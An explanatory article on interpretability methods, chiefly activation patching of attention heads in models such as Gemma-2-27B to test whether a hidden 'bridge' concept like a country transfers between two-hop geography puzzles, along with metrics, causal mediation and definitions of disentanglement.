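# Attention heads that move an abstract concept between contexts: evidence from activation patching in large transformer models

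## What is an attention head, and what would it mean for one to carry a concept?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. At each position in a text, a head reads from that position and earlier ones and adds a vector to the model's running record of the current position. Researchers have found a few heads whose output seems to represent a concept the text never mentions. For example, when a prompt asks about Sydney and calls for the answer "Canberra", the output seems to represent Australia. When researchers copy that output into a different kind of prompt, the model often switches to an answer that fits Australia. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour, which Barez, Wu and colleagues survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

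Hidden steps of this kind matter for oversight. People can monitor an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) points out that the value of this monitoring depends on whether the model needs to write its steps down.

### Inside a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons, processes each position separately. Both the heads and the MLP add their results to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework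 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless a later component cancels it.

The model predicts the next token from the stream at the final position, the last token of the prompt. After the last layer, it converts the vector there into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation. Earlier text can affect this prediction only if attention heads move information from it to the final position.

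Each head consists of a query-key part, which determines where it reads, and a value-output part, which determines what it writes. Let x_i be the residual stream at the current position i, and x_j the stream at some position j that is no later than i. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query and x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of the two is the score for that pair of positions:

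score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j), which are positive and add up to 1 over all the positions j. The value-output part then uses two further matrices, W_V and W_O, to build the vector that the head adds at position i:

output(i) = W_O Σ_j A(i, j) W_V x_j

The head takes a weighted average of the positions it reads and converts it into a form that later layers can use. Real models add refinements, such as a way of encoding word order, but where the head reads and what it copies remain separate. The vector x_j is the running stream at position j, which can contain more than the word itself. By the middle layers, the stream at "Sydney" may hold much more than the name, so a head that reads there can pick up information that isn't stated in the text.

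*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines the two parts of a head separately in a simple case. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A small set of heads is mostly responsible for this completion. Their value-output parts move "Sally" from its first occurrence to the end of the prompt. Their query-key parts direct attention to that token, which gets a higher score for being a name and a further increase for being the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed only the "name of an aunt or uncle" component from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. The researchers caution that this description holds for the prompt they studied, and they expect the same heads to play other roles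 elsewhere.

### A puzzle with an unstated middle step

"Sally" is there in the prompt for a head to copy. To find out whether a head can supply a concept that is absent from the prompt, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, use puzzles such as this one:

Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,

The right continuation is "Beijing". Each worked example, or shot, pairs a city with the capital of its country. The prompt doesn't include the country names or the rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. The final position is the comma after "Shanghai".

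Hong and colleagues describe every such pair by a five-part record, (S, r₁, B, r₂, T). S is the source entity, here Shanghai. The relation r₁, "belongs to the country of", links Shanghai to the bridge concept B, China. The relation r₂, "has capital", links China to the target T, Beijing. This is a two-hop puzzle, with one hop for each relation. The prompt never includes B. It lists S₁, T₁, S₂, T₂ and so on up to the last source entity, Sₙ, and leaves Tₙ for the model to supply.

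Different puzzles can share the same bridge concept. Hong and colleagues use three source types (cities, universities and landmarks) and two target types (capitals and telephone calling codes). Japan, for example, is the unstated link between Nagoya University and 81, and also between Okinawa and Tokyo. They focus on Google's Gemma-2-27B. For this model, these puzzles require more examples than one-hop puzzles such as country to capital, but its accuracy is high with 20 examples.

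### Two routes to the same answer

The model may get from Shanghai to Beijing directly, or it may first represent China and then look up its capital. Plenty of text mentions the two cities together, so training could leave an association between them that doesn't depend on any representation of China. The direct route might also be more general than a memorised pair. If the vectors for capitals all lie in roughly the same direction from the vectors for other cities in their countries, one fixed shift would solve many puzzles of this kind.

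A model could reach "Beijing" from a landmark by first working out the country or by going directly to the capital, and its accuracy wouldn't show which route it took. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave language models eighteen kinds of two-step task, including landmark to country to capital, with ten worked examples in each prompt. They then decoded the residual stream into vocabulary words at each layer and looked for the middle step. When Llama 3 (3B), a small model from Meta, had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym showed up clearly before the answer. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it reached correct answers with no decodable trace of the director. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the middle step (r² = 0.22, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). Whether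 a single fixed shift could carry a task's inputs to its answers was a much better predictor of the direct route (r² = 0.65). The models may still compute a middle step that this decoding misses, though Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with another decoding method and with interventions on the model.

A model can have the facts "Shanghai is in China" and "the capital of China is Beijing" and still be unable to chain them. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that when Llama 3 (3B) answered each hop correctly on its own, it failed the combined question in 20 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

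Carefully chosen questions can at least rule out memorised answers. Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts, which cannot have appeared together in earlier training text. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is hard to explain without a middle step. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt instead built questions from real facts that people are unlikely to have put together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without writing any reasoning, but with a run of meaningless filler tokens after the question, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop ones. The much older GPT-4 answered 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. This is good evidence that recent models can take hidden steps,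 but it doesn't show which components are involved, or whether a model takes such a step for Shanghai and Beijing, where a memorised association would be enough.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to look for two-step reasoning inside a model. Hong and colleagues based their puzzles on its question set. Using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", Yang and colleagues tested whether Stevie Wonder became easier to detect inside the model, and whether strengthening that signal led the model to make better use of what it had learned about his mother. For some types of relation, they found signs of both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop, from song to singer, and moderate for the second, from singer to mother.

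The two routes can also operate together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The shortcut alone cannot easily explain that change. They present the case as an existence proof and say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Finding that a model uses an intermediate concept, such as the country, therefore does not necessarily mean that it always does so or that it uses no other route.

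### Four claims in one

Suppose the model does use the concept of China as an intermediate step in producing the answer "Beijing". The statement that one particular head carries that concept combines four claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

In one sense, a head carries a concept if the concept is in its output. The vector that the head adds at the final position should be much the same whenever the bridge concept is China, and different when it is Canada. This is a weak test within a single type of puzzle, because every city puzzle about China has the answer Beijing, and a vector that simply meant "Beijing" would pass. Changing the target type separates the concept from the answer, since the answer for China becomes 86 when the puzzle asks for a calling code. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers trained many small classifiers to detect facts about language in networks'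 activations, and found many that were present. More generally, Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from presence alone.

The concept should also come from the position of the source entity. In the Shanghai prompt, the head's attention weights should fall on the tokens of "Shanghai", and its value-output part should move the country from there to the final position. An earlier head might already have moved China to the final position, where a later head could read it and add it again. The later head's output would then contain the concept, even though the earlier head had moved it from "Shanghai".

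Later layers then have to use what the head adds. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts and on two-hop questions that combined some of those facts. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the group used in the training questions, and it improved noticeably but only partly when just the second fact did. When it had seen the second fact only in isolation, it failed however long it was trained, even though its lower layers still correctly formed the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop. The upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output but had no practice applying the second relation to an internal vector. Training them further on exactly that improved the results substantially. A search for the bridge entity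 would therefore have found it even on questions the network could not answer.

The last claim is that the head's output works in other contexts. If it stands for China, it should do so whether the prompt mentions Shanghai or a Chinese university, and whether the answer is a capital or a calling code. A vector that worked only in city-to-capital puzzles might be part of a direct mapping from Shanghai to Beijing. Kamath and colleagues' warning that a head's role can differ from prompt to prompt applies here. In the small network of Zhang and colleagues, this independence from context developed gradually. They replaced the vector for a bridge entity with one formed for the same entity in response to a different fact, and checked whether the network still answered correctly. Early in training it seldom did. The success rate then rose along with accuracy on new two-hop questions, which fits the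 idea that the network could combine facts in new ways once it represented an entity similarly across contexts.

Their vectors came from the whole residual stream of a toy model, and each swap stayed within a single entity. Hong and colleagues apply a stricter version of the test to single heads and pairs of heads in a large pretrained model. They take a head's output from a prompt about one country and put it into a prompt about another country, with a different kind of question and a different kind of answer. This procedure is called activation patching.

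## How does activation patching test whether a concept transfers between prompts?

Hong and colleagues take a head's output at the final position of a donor prompt (which they call "alternative") and patch it into a recipient prompt ("normal"). If this vector represents a country, the recipient's answer should change to one that fits the donor's country. The test therefore provides evidence on two of the four claims above: that later layers use what the head adds, and that it still works in a different context.

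### Three runs of the model

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* gives the following pair as an example. The recipient asks for a capital:

Shanghai, Beijing. Busan, Seoul. ... Birmingham,

The donor asks for a telephone calling code:

Nagoya University, 81. ... EPFL,

The recipient's answer is London. EPFL is a Swiss university, so the donor's answer is 41, the calling code of Switzerland, which the paper's main text misprints as 11. The experiment then goes as follows:

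1. Run the model on the donor prompt and store the chosen head's output at the final position, the comma after "EPFL".
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt and record its logits for the next token.
3. Run the recipient prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head at the final position, replace the head's output with the stored vector.
4. Let the later layers run as usual, and compare the new logits with those from step 2.
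5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, and for every other head of interest.

Because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, the replacement amounts to a subtraction and an addition. If s is the recipient's stream just after the head's layer, a_R the head's own output and a_D the stored one, then, apart from some rescaling inside the model, the new stream is

s − a_R + a_D

The patch removes the head's original output as well as inserting the donor's vector. If the original output contributed "United Kingdom", support for London may fall regardless of what the donor's vector contains.

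The patch doesn't change anything at earlier positions, because information in these models flows only forward through the text. Later heads can still read "Birmingham", and the pairs "Shanghai, Beijing" and "Busan, Seoul" still indicate that the answer should be a capital. The donor's examples and question affect the recipient run only through the one stored vector.

But that vector reflects everything the model computed before it in the donor run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching a late component can be enough to produce a behaviour even when earlier components did essential work. A head that only relays "Switzerland" from an earlier head could therefore pass this test.

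### An idea from causal mediation analysis

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the different ways a cause produces an effect. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug acts directly on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so it mediates an indirect effect of the drug. The direct and indirect effects are hard to measure separately in people, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but researchers can easily rerun a language model on the same prompt and change one thing each time.

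Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators to study gender bias. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4 per cent of the time and "he" 3.1 per cent, a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect. They found a neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the text but giving the neuron the value it takes for "man". They found the direct effect by changing the word but holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

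They applied the same method to attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. Those interventions changed the attention weights, which determine where a head reads from. Hong and colleagues instead replace a head's output, which tests more directly whether that output holds a concept. In their experiment, the prompt corresponds to the drug, the head to the aspirin, and the model's answer to the patient's health.

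### Swapping, removing and adding noise

A simpler experiment, called ablation, removes the head's contribution altogether. The two common forms are zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over many prompts. If London's logit falls, the head was contributing something useful, but that could have been the country, the fact that the answer is a capital, or the fact that the text is a list of pairs. Ablation disturbs all of these at once, while a swap from a well-chosen donor changes only some of them.

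In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model is given the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the parts that deal with the language. They recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because patched-in activations tend to be less abnormal for the model. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which has no special meaning as an output value. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, classes zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction.

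Ablation helps to interpret the result of a swap. Suppose the logit for London falls by three when the Swiss vector replaces the head's output, and falls by the same amount when the head is ablated by substituting its average output. The fall then probably comes from removing "United Kingdom", and only a rise in the logit for Bern would point to Switzerland. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes patching as strongest when combined with ablation, new families of prompts and control patches from unrelated states.

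The third option is to add noise (random numbers) to the vectors for the key word, here "Birmingham", and then restore one activation from the run without noise to see whether this brings back the answer "London". Meng and colleagues made this approach well known in 2022 with a study of factual recall. It can show that a component helps produce the right answer, but noise does not replace Birmingham with a city in another country, so there is no second country to transfer.

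Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that adding noise can also locate a computation differently from swapping the key word for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain heads normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they split it almost equally between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that guide these heads brought back the full preference for the correct name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise.

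Zhang and Nanda concluded that noise probably breaks the mechanism under study, and recommended swapping words instead wherever possible. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, much smaller than Gemma-2-27B. Hong and colleagues follow the recommendation by using ordinary puzzles with a right answer for both prompts.

### The type-corrected answer

The two prompts differ more here than is usual. Researchers normally choose a pair that is identical except for the concept of interest, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does in its study of grammar. For the capital puzzle, that would mean keeping the same examples and replacing "Birmingham" with "Lausanne". But then a vector that simply meant "Bern" would also pass the test, as with the Beijing puzzles above.

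With a calling-code donor, the donor's answer is 41, and its prompt contains no request for the capital, Bern. If only the country moves across, the later layers should combine Switzerland with the recipient's request for a capital and produce "Bern" rather than London or 41. Bern is the type-corrected answer, meaning the donor's bridge concept expressed in the recipient's target type. Hong and colleagues measure all such cross-type patches using this answer instead of the donor's actual answer, and call the experiment "slightly unorthodox" for this reason.

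The example distinguishes between four hypotheses about what the head's output encodes. The predictions below assume that patching this head alone can change the model's answer.

| What the head's output holds | What the swap replaces | Predicted answer | London's lead over Bern | Bern's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge concept | United Kingdom by Switzerland | Bern | Reverses | Rises to the top |
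| Finished answer | London by 41 | 41 | Shrinks, because London loses support | Little change |
| Answer type | Capital by calling code | 44, the British calling code | Little change, because both capitals lose support | Falls |
| Nothing that later layers use | Nothing relevant | London | No change | No change |

Real heads may produce results between those in these rows. If several heads supply the country, replacing one leaves the others contributing "United Kingdom", so Bern may become more likely without becoming the top prediction. A head might also hold a mixture, such as the country and some information about the type of answer.

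The table leaves out another possibility. While working on the donor prompt, the model might activate everything it associates with Switzerland, including Bern, so the patch would carry a finished "Bern" after all. Hong and colleagues therefore checked Gemma-2-27B's confidence in answers of the wrong type, such as China's calling code when the puzzle asks for its capital, and found that it was negligible. This makes the objection less likely, but the check covers only the model's final output, and an association could be present in the middle layers and disappear later.

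According to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), patching can redirect a model only if its activations have a systematic structure. Otherwise, the later layers could not make sense of a vector from a different puzzle, and the patch would just spoil the output. The paper describes activations for simple sentences as combinations of words and their grammatical roles, such as subject or object. Patches calculated from this description, without a second run of the language model, gave almost the same results as ordinary patching. For a cross-type swap to produce "Bern", the structure would have to keep the country separate enough from the type of answer.

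### Logit differences and ranks

To measure the effect, Hong and colleagues begin with the logit difference, the amount by which the model favours the recipient's answer over the type-corrected one:

difference = logit(London) − logit(Bern)

They calculate it with and without the patch, average each over the prompts, and express the change as a fraction of the original difference:

variation = (difference before − difference after) / difference before

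In an invented example, London has a logit of 18 and Bern has 12 before the patch, a difference of 6. After it, London has 14 and Bern has 15.5, so the difference is −1.5. The variation is (6 + 1.5) / 6 = 1.25. A value of 0 means the patch didn't change London's lead, 1 means the two answers are level, and anything above 1 means Bern is ahead. A negative value means London's lead grew. In Zhang and Nanda's work, 1 instead means complete recovery of the original behaviour.

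Now suppose that London falls to 15 while Bern stays at 12. The difference is 3, and the variation is (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5. That looks like a substantial effect, even though Bern never rose. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as a known weakness of the measure, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately will usually lower the score of its leading answer most, which reduces the difference.

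This is why Hong and colleagues also report the rank of the type-corrected answer among all tokens in the vocabulary. They give it as a reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.1 for the tenth and 0.001 for the thousandth. In the second example, Bern's rank stays the same if no other logit changes. In the first, Bern moves up, and it becomes the model's answer if no other token has a logit above 15.5. Without a patch, the type-corrected answer typically ranks in the hundreds or thousands in Gemma-2-27B, so a move into the top ten is hard to explain by a drop in London's logit alone. The results often appear as percentiles. A reciprocal rank of 0.1 at the 30th percentile means that the answer reached the top ten on about 70 per cent of prompts.

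Rank also has drawbacks, because a small change in a token's logit can move it past many close competitors, while a large change can leave its rank the same. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for searching through a model's components. They advise calculating several, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

Probability, the most familiar measure, is less suitable here. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Since Bern's probability starts near zero, a patch could raise its logit considerably but barely change its probability. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so it could hardly fall further. One head known to work against the right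 name showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability.

### Why the size of an effect depends on the prompt

A variation of 1.25 depends on the rest of the model as well as on how strongly the head carries a country, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They used the mathematics of causal mediation to find that the two directions of patching between a pair of prompts measure different things.

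Write Y(R, D) for a score, such as a logit difference, when the model runs on the recipient prompt with the head's output from the donor. Y(R, R) is then the score on the recipient with no patch. Exchanging the head's two outputs changes the score by Y(R, R) − Y(R, D) in the recipient prompt, and by Y(D, R) − Y(D, D) in the donor prompt. The gap between these two effects is the interaction:

interaction = [Y(R, R) − Y(R, D)] − [Y(D, R) − Y(D, D)]

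The gap between the two patching results is zero when the head's contribution has the same effect whatever the rest of the model does. In real models, the effect often varies. For example, one head in GPT-2 small copies the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Putting its normal output into a run on an altered prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575. Replacing its output in a run on the normal prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model already favoured the right answer.

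Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the exchange moves the head's output, how far the change of prompt moves everything else, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two states. The first two are small when the prompts are similar. When a pair differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, patching in the two directions ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). When the names in the John-and-Mary sentences were replaced with unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

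Cross-type donors differ from their recipients in their examples, source type and target type, so large interactions are possible. A successful swap still shows that the vector can bring the concept of Switzerland into that recipient prompt. But it doesn't show that the head's effect would be equally strong in every prompt, and the most important heads may differ between experiments. Repeating the test with other combinations of types is therefore more informative than adding prompts of the same kind. Hong and colleagues tested many combinations, with at least 100 prompts in each.

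A successful swap also doesn't show that the head is necessary. Two heads may each supply the country, and either may be enough. Other heads sometimes compensate when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which the other heads restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

### Patching heads in pairs

In Gemma-2-27B, Hong and colleagues patch two heads at a time because the model uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several heads share keys and values. The two heads in a pair have separate queries, so they can attend to different positions, but they use the same value vector at each position. If both read the country from "Birmingham", replacing the output of only one leaves the other still adding "United Kingdom" to the residual stream. Hong and colleagues found that patching pairs tends to produce stronger effects than patching single heads.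 They write a pair as (24,30;31), meaning heads 30 and 31 in layer 24.

Patching two heads together measures only their combined effect, and either head might account for most of it. Effects also need not add up. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of 26 heads known to matter for the John-and-Mary task lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only about 3.7. A joint effect can also exceed the sum of the separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum.

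### Making the patched vector stronger

Hong and colleagues also multiply the donor's vector by a constant c before inserting it, so that the new stream is

s − a_R + c·a_D

Multiplying the patched vector by a positive factor c changes its length but not its direction, and c = 1 gives the ordinary swap. A larger c gives the donor's country more weight relative to what the rest of the recipient run contributes about the United Kingdom. Later layers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so a longer patch reduces the relative share of everything else.

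The experiments scaled the vector by constants of 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. In some experiments, the constant hardly mattered. Where scaling helped, the best constant was usually around 2, and the improvement levelled off or reversed at 4. In one case, the type-corrected answer ranked first on about 50 per cent of prompts at 2, but on only slightly above 40 per cent at 4. A plausible reason is that a very long vector overwhelms the information about whether the recipient prompt calls for a capital or a calling code, which the model needs as much as the country.

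The unscaled swap is better evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves. If Bern becomes the model's answer only at c = 2, later layers can evidently treat the direction as Switzerland, but the head's normal output was too weak to decide the answer in that prompt. Scaling also moves the model further from its normal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often move models away from these states, and note that some experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. This may be harmless, or it may produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in language models and tested for them with scaled patches and other interventions. They found almost no sign of the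 problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models.

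## What counts as a disentangled representation?

If patching one head changes the answer from "London" to "Bern", later layers can evidently use the head's output as a representation of Switzerland. Hong and colleagues go further and describe the country as "disentangled" from the rest of the puzzle. Researchers use that word for at least three properties. Suppose a head writes one vector when a puzzle about Florence asks for a capital and a different vector when it asks for a calling code.

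Invariance means that a head's output vector for a country is the same whatever kind of answer the prompt asks for. Separation means that the model represents both the country and the answer type, but in different heads or in different subspaces (sets of directions) of one head's output. Independent control means that changing the country to Spain leaves the answer type unchanged, so a request for a capital now produces "Madrid". A single head's output cannot be fully invariant and also separate the country from the answer type, because an invariant output contains no information about the answer type. Independent control also depends on later layers, which determine how a change in the vector affects the answer.

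### Definitions from representation learning

Much of the earlier work on disentangling concerns networks that learn compact descriptions of images. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed a formal definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, using a small grid world as their example. An object in this world has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a colour, and each can change without affecting the other two. A representation of the world is disentangled if its vector space divides into independent subspaces, one for each kind of change, so that changing the object's colour affects only the colour subspace.

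Let f(w) be the vector for a state of the world w, and let g be a change to that state. There must be a matching change to the vectors, also written g, such that

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

In other words, changing the world and then encoding it gives the same vector as encoding it first and then changing the vector. This property is called equivariance. If there are two factors, the vector must also split into parts v₁ and v₂ that respond separately:

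(g₁, g₂) · (v₁, v₂) = (g₁ · v₁, g₂ · v₂)

In the geography puzzles, g₁ could exchange Italy for Spain and g₂ could exchange capitals for calling codes. Then v₁ must change only when the country changes, and v₂ only when the answer type changes. Higgins and colleagues distinguish this definition from a usage in computer vision, where disentangling means keeping what a task needs and discarding "nuisance" variables, such as the lighting. A head with the same vector for Italy in every type of puzzle would be disentangled in the computer vision sense.

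Their definition is relative to a chosen list of factors. It allows a subspace to have any number of dimensions and to lie at any angle to the individual neurons. It also rules out some intuitive choices of factors. For example, rotations about the three axes cannot have three independent subspaces, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order.

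When Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) reviewed the field in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, no formal definition of a disentangled representation was widely accepted. They used the common intuition that changing one factor in the data should change one factor in the representation. They proved that no method can find such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data and the model. For example, if two independent properties both follow a standard bell curve, their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve. The data could have come from either pair, but a representation that separates one pair mixes the other.

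They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets and scored them with six metrics of disentanglement. Five of the metrics ranked the models at least mildly similarly. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each dimension of the representation depends on at most one factor. Agreement varied between data sets, and a follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports systematic differences between the metrics.

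The impossibility result doesn't apply to Hong and colleagues' experiments, because they choose the factors and know the country and answer type of every prompt. But their conclusions apply only to those factors. A head could separate the country from the answer type and still mix the country with something they didn't vary, such as the language of the prompt.

### What cosine similarity can miss

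The main test in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* measures the cosine similarity between a head's outputs on many pairs of prompts. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers describe the country as disentangled if outputs for the same country are similar and outputs for different countries are not.

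Consider an invented head with these outputs:

| Prompt | Head's output |
|---|---|
| Italy, capital | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Italy, calling code | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
| Spain, capital | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| Spain, calling code | (0, 3, 0, 1) |

Every vector has length √10. The two Italian vectors have a dot product of 9, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. The two vectors for capitals have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.1. If both the country and the answer type differ, the cosine is 0.

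A plot of these values would show one clear cluster for each country. Yet the answer type can be recovered perfectly by subtracting the fourth number from the third, which gives 1 for a capital and −1 for a calling code. The clusters show that the country dominates the vector, but they don't rule out other factors.

Clear clusters can also form when country and answer type are not separated. Suppose the head marks the answer type with the third and fourth numbers for Italy, but with a fifth and sixth number for Spain. The cosine within each country is still 0.9, and every cosine between countries falls to 0, so the clusters look even cleaner. But part of the vector now depends on both country and answer type, which violates the formal definition. A rule for reading the answer type learned from prompts about Italy would fail on prompts about Spain.

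The opposite mistake is to conclude from high similarity between countries that the head hardly distinguishes them. If the head added a constant fifth number, 10, to all four original vectors, the cosine would be 0.99 within Italy and 0.92 between the two capital prompts, but the country would be exactly as easy to read as before.

### Comparing the order of similarities

Representational similarity analysis avoids this last problem by using the order of the cosines instead of their size. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, apply it to individual attention heads as follows:

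1. Calculate the cosine between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts.
2. Make a second matrix with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for each pair that doesn't.
3. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair once.

A high score means that pairs with the same concept tend to be the most similar. For the invented head, the score for country is 0.87. Adding the constant fifth number doesn't change the score, because the cosines stay in the same order.

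Researchers can also build the second matrix for another factor to see whether the head's outputs cluster by that factor instead. For the invented head, the score for answer type is 0, even though the answer type is perfectly readable. Pairs that share only their answer type have a cosine of 0.1, which ranks them below pairs that share a country and above pairs that share nothing. A strong factor can therefore hide a weaker one, so a score of 0 for a factor is not evidence that the head's outputs are invariant to it.

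Opiełka and colleagues used 1,050 prompts covering seven relations, such as antonyms and synonyms, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. They chose the heads with the highest scores for the relation and summed their outputs. In Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting vectors grouped mainly by relation but still formed a weaker cluster by question format, with a mean cosine of 0.55. The chosen heads were therefore more invariant than others, but not fully so. Most of them were not the heads that activation patching picks out.

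### Reading a factor with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a vector's components. For the invented head, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1, −1) predicts the answer type perfectly. Probes can therefore detect a minor factor that is not visible in the clusters. To check whether a head's vector for Italy is invariant, a researcher should train a probe to predict the answer type, not the country. If the probe fails, that supports invariance but doesn't prove it, because the information might be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

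A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because later layers may read a different direction from the one that best predicts the property. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the vector.

### Swapping part of a vector

Instead of replacing a head's whole output, a patch can replace only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. If r is the recipient's vector, d the donor's and P the projection onto the subspace, the new vector is

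r − P r + P d

For the invented head, the subspace is the first two numbers. With "Italy, calling code" as the recipient and "Spain, capital" as the donor, the swap turns (3, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 3, 0, 1), the vector for Spain's calling code. A full swap would have produced (0, 3, 1, 0), which also changes the answer type.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to swap. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing methods of finding them. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For a city, these include its country, language, continent and time zone.

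Suppose a method has proposed a subspace that encodes a city's continent. As the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the swap replaces the part of the Paris representation in that subspace with the corresponding part for Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, and the Iso (isolation) score is the share that correctly stay the same. The benchmark averages the two into a single disentanglement score.

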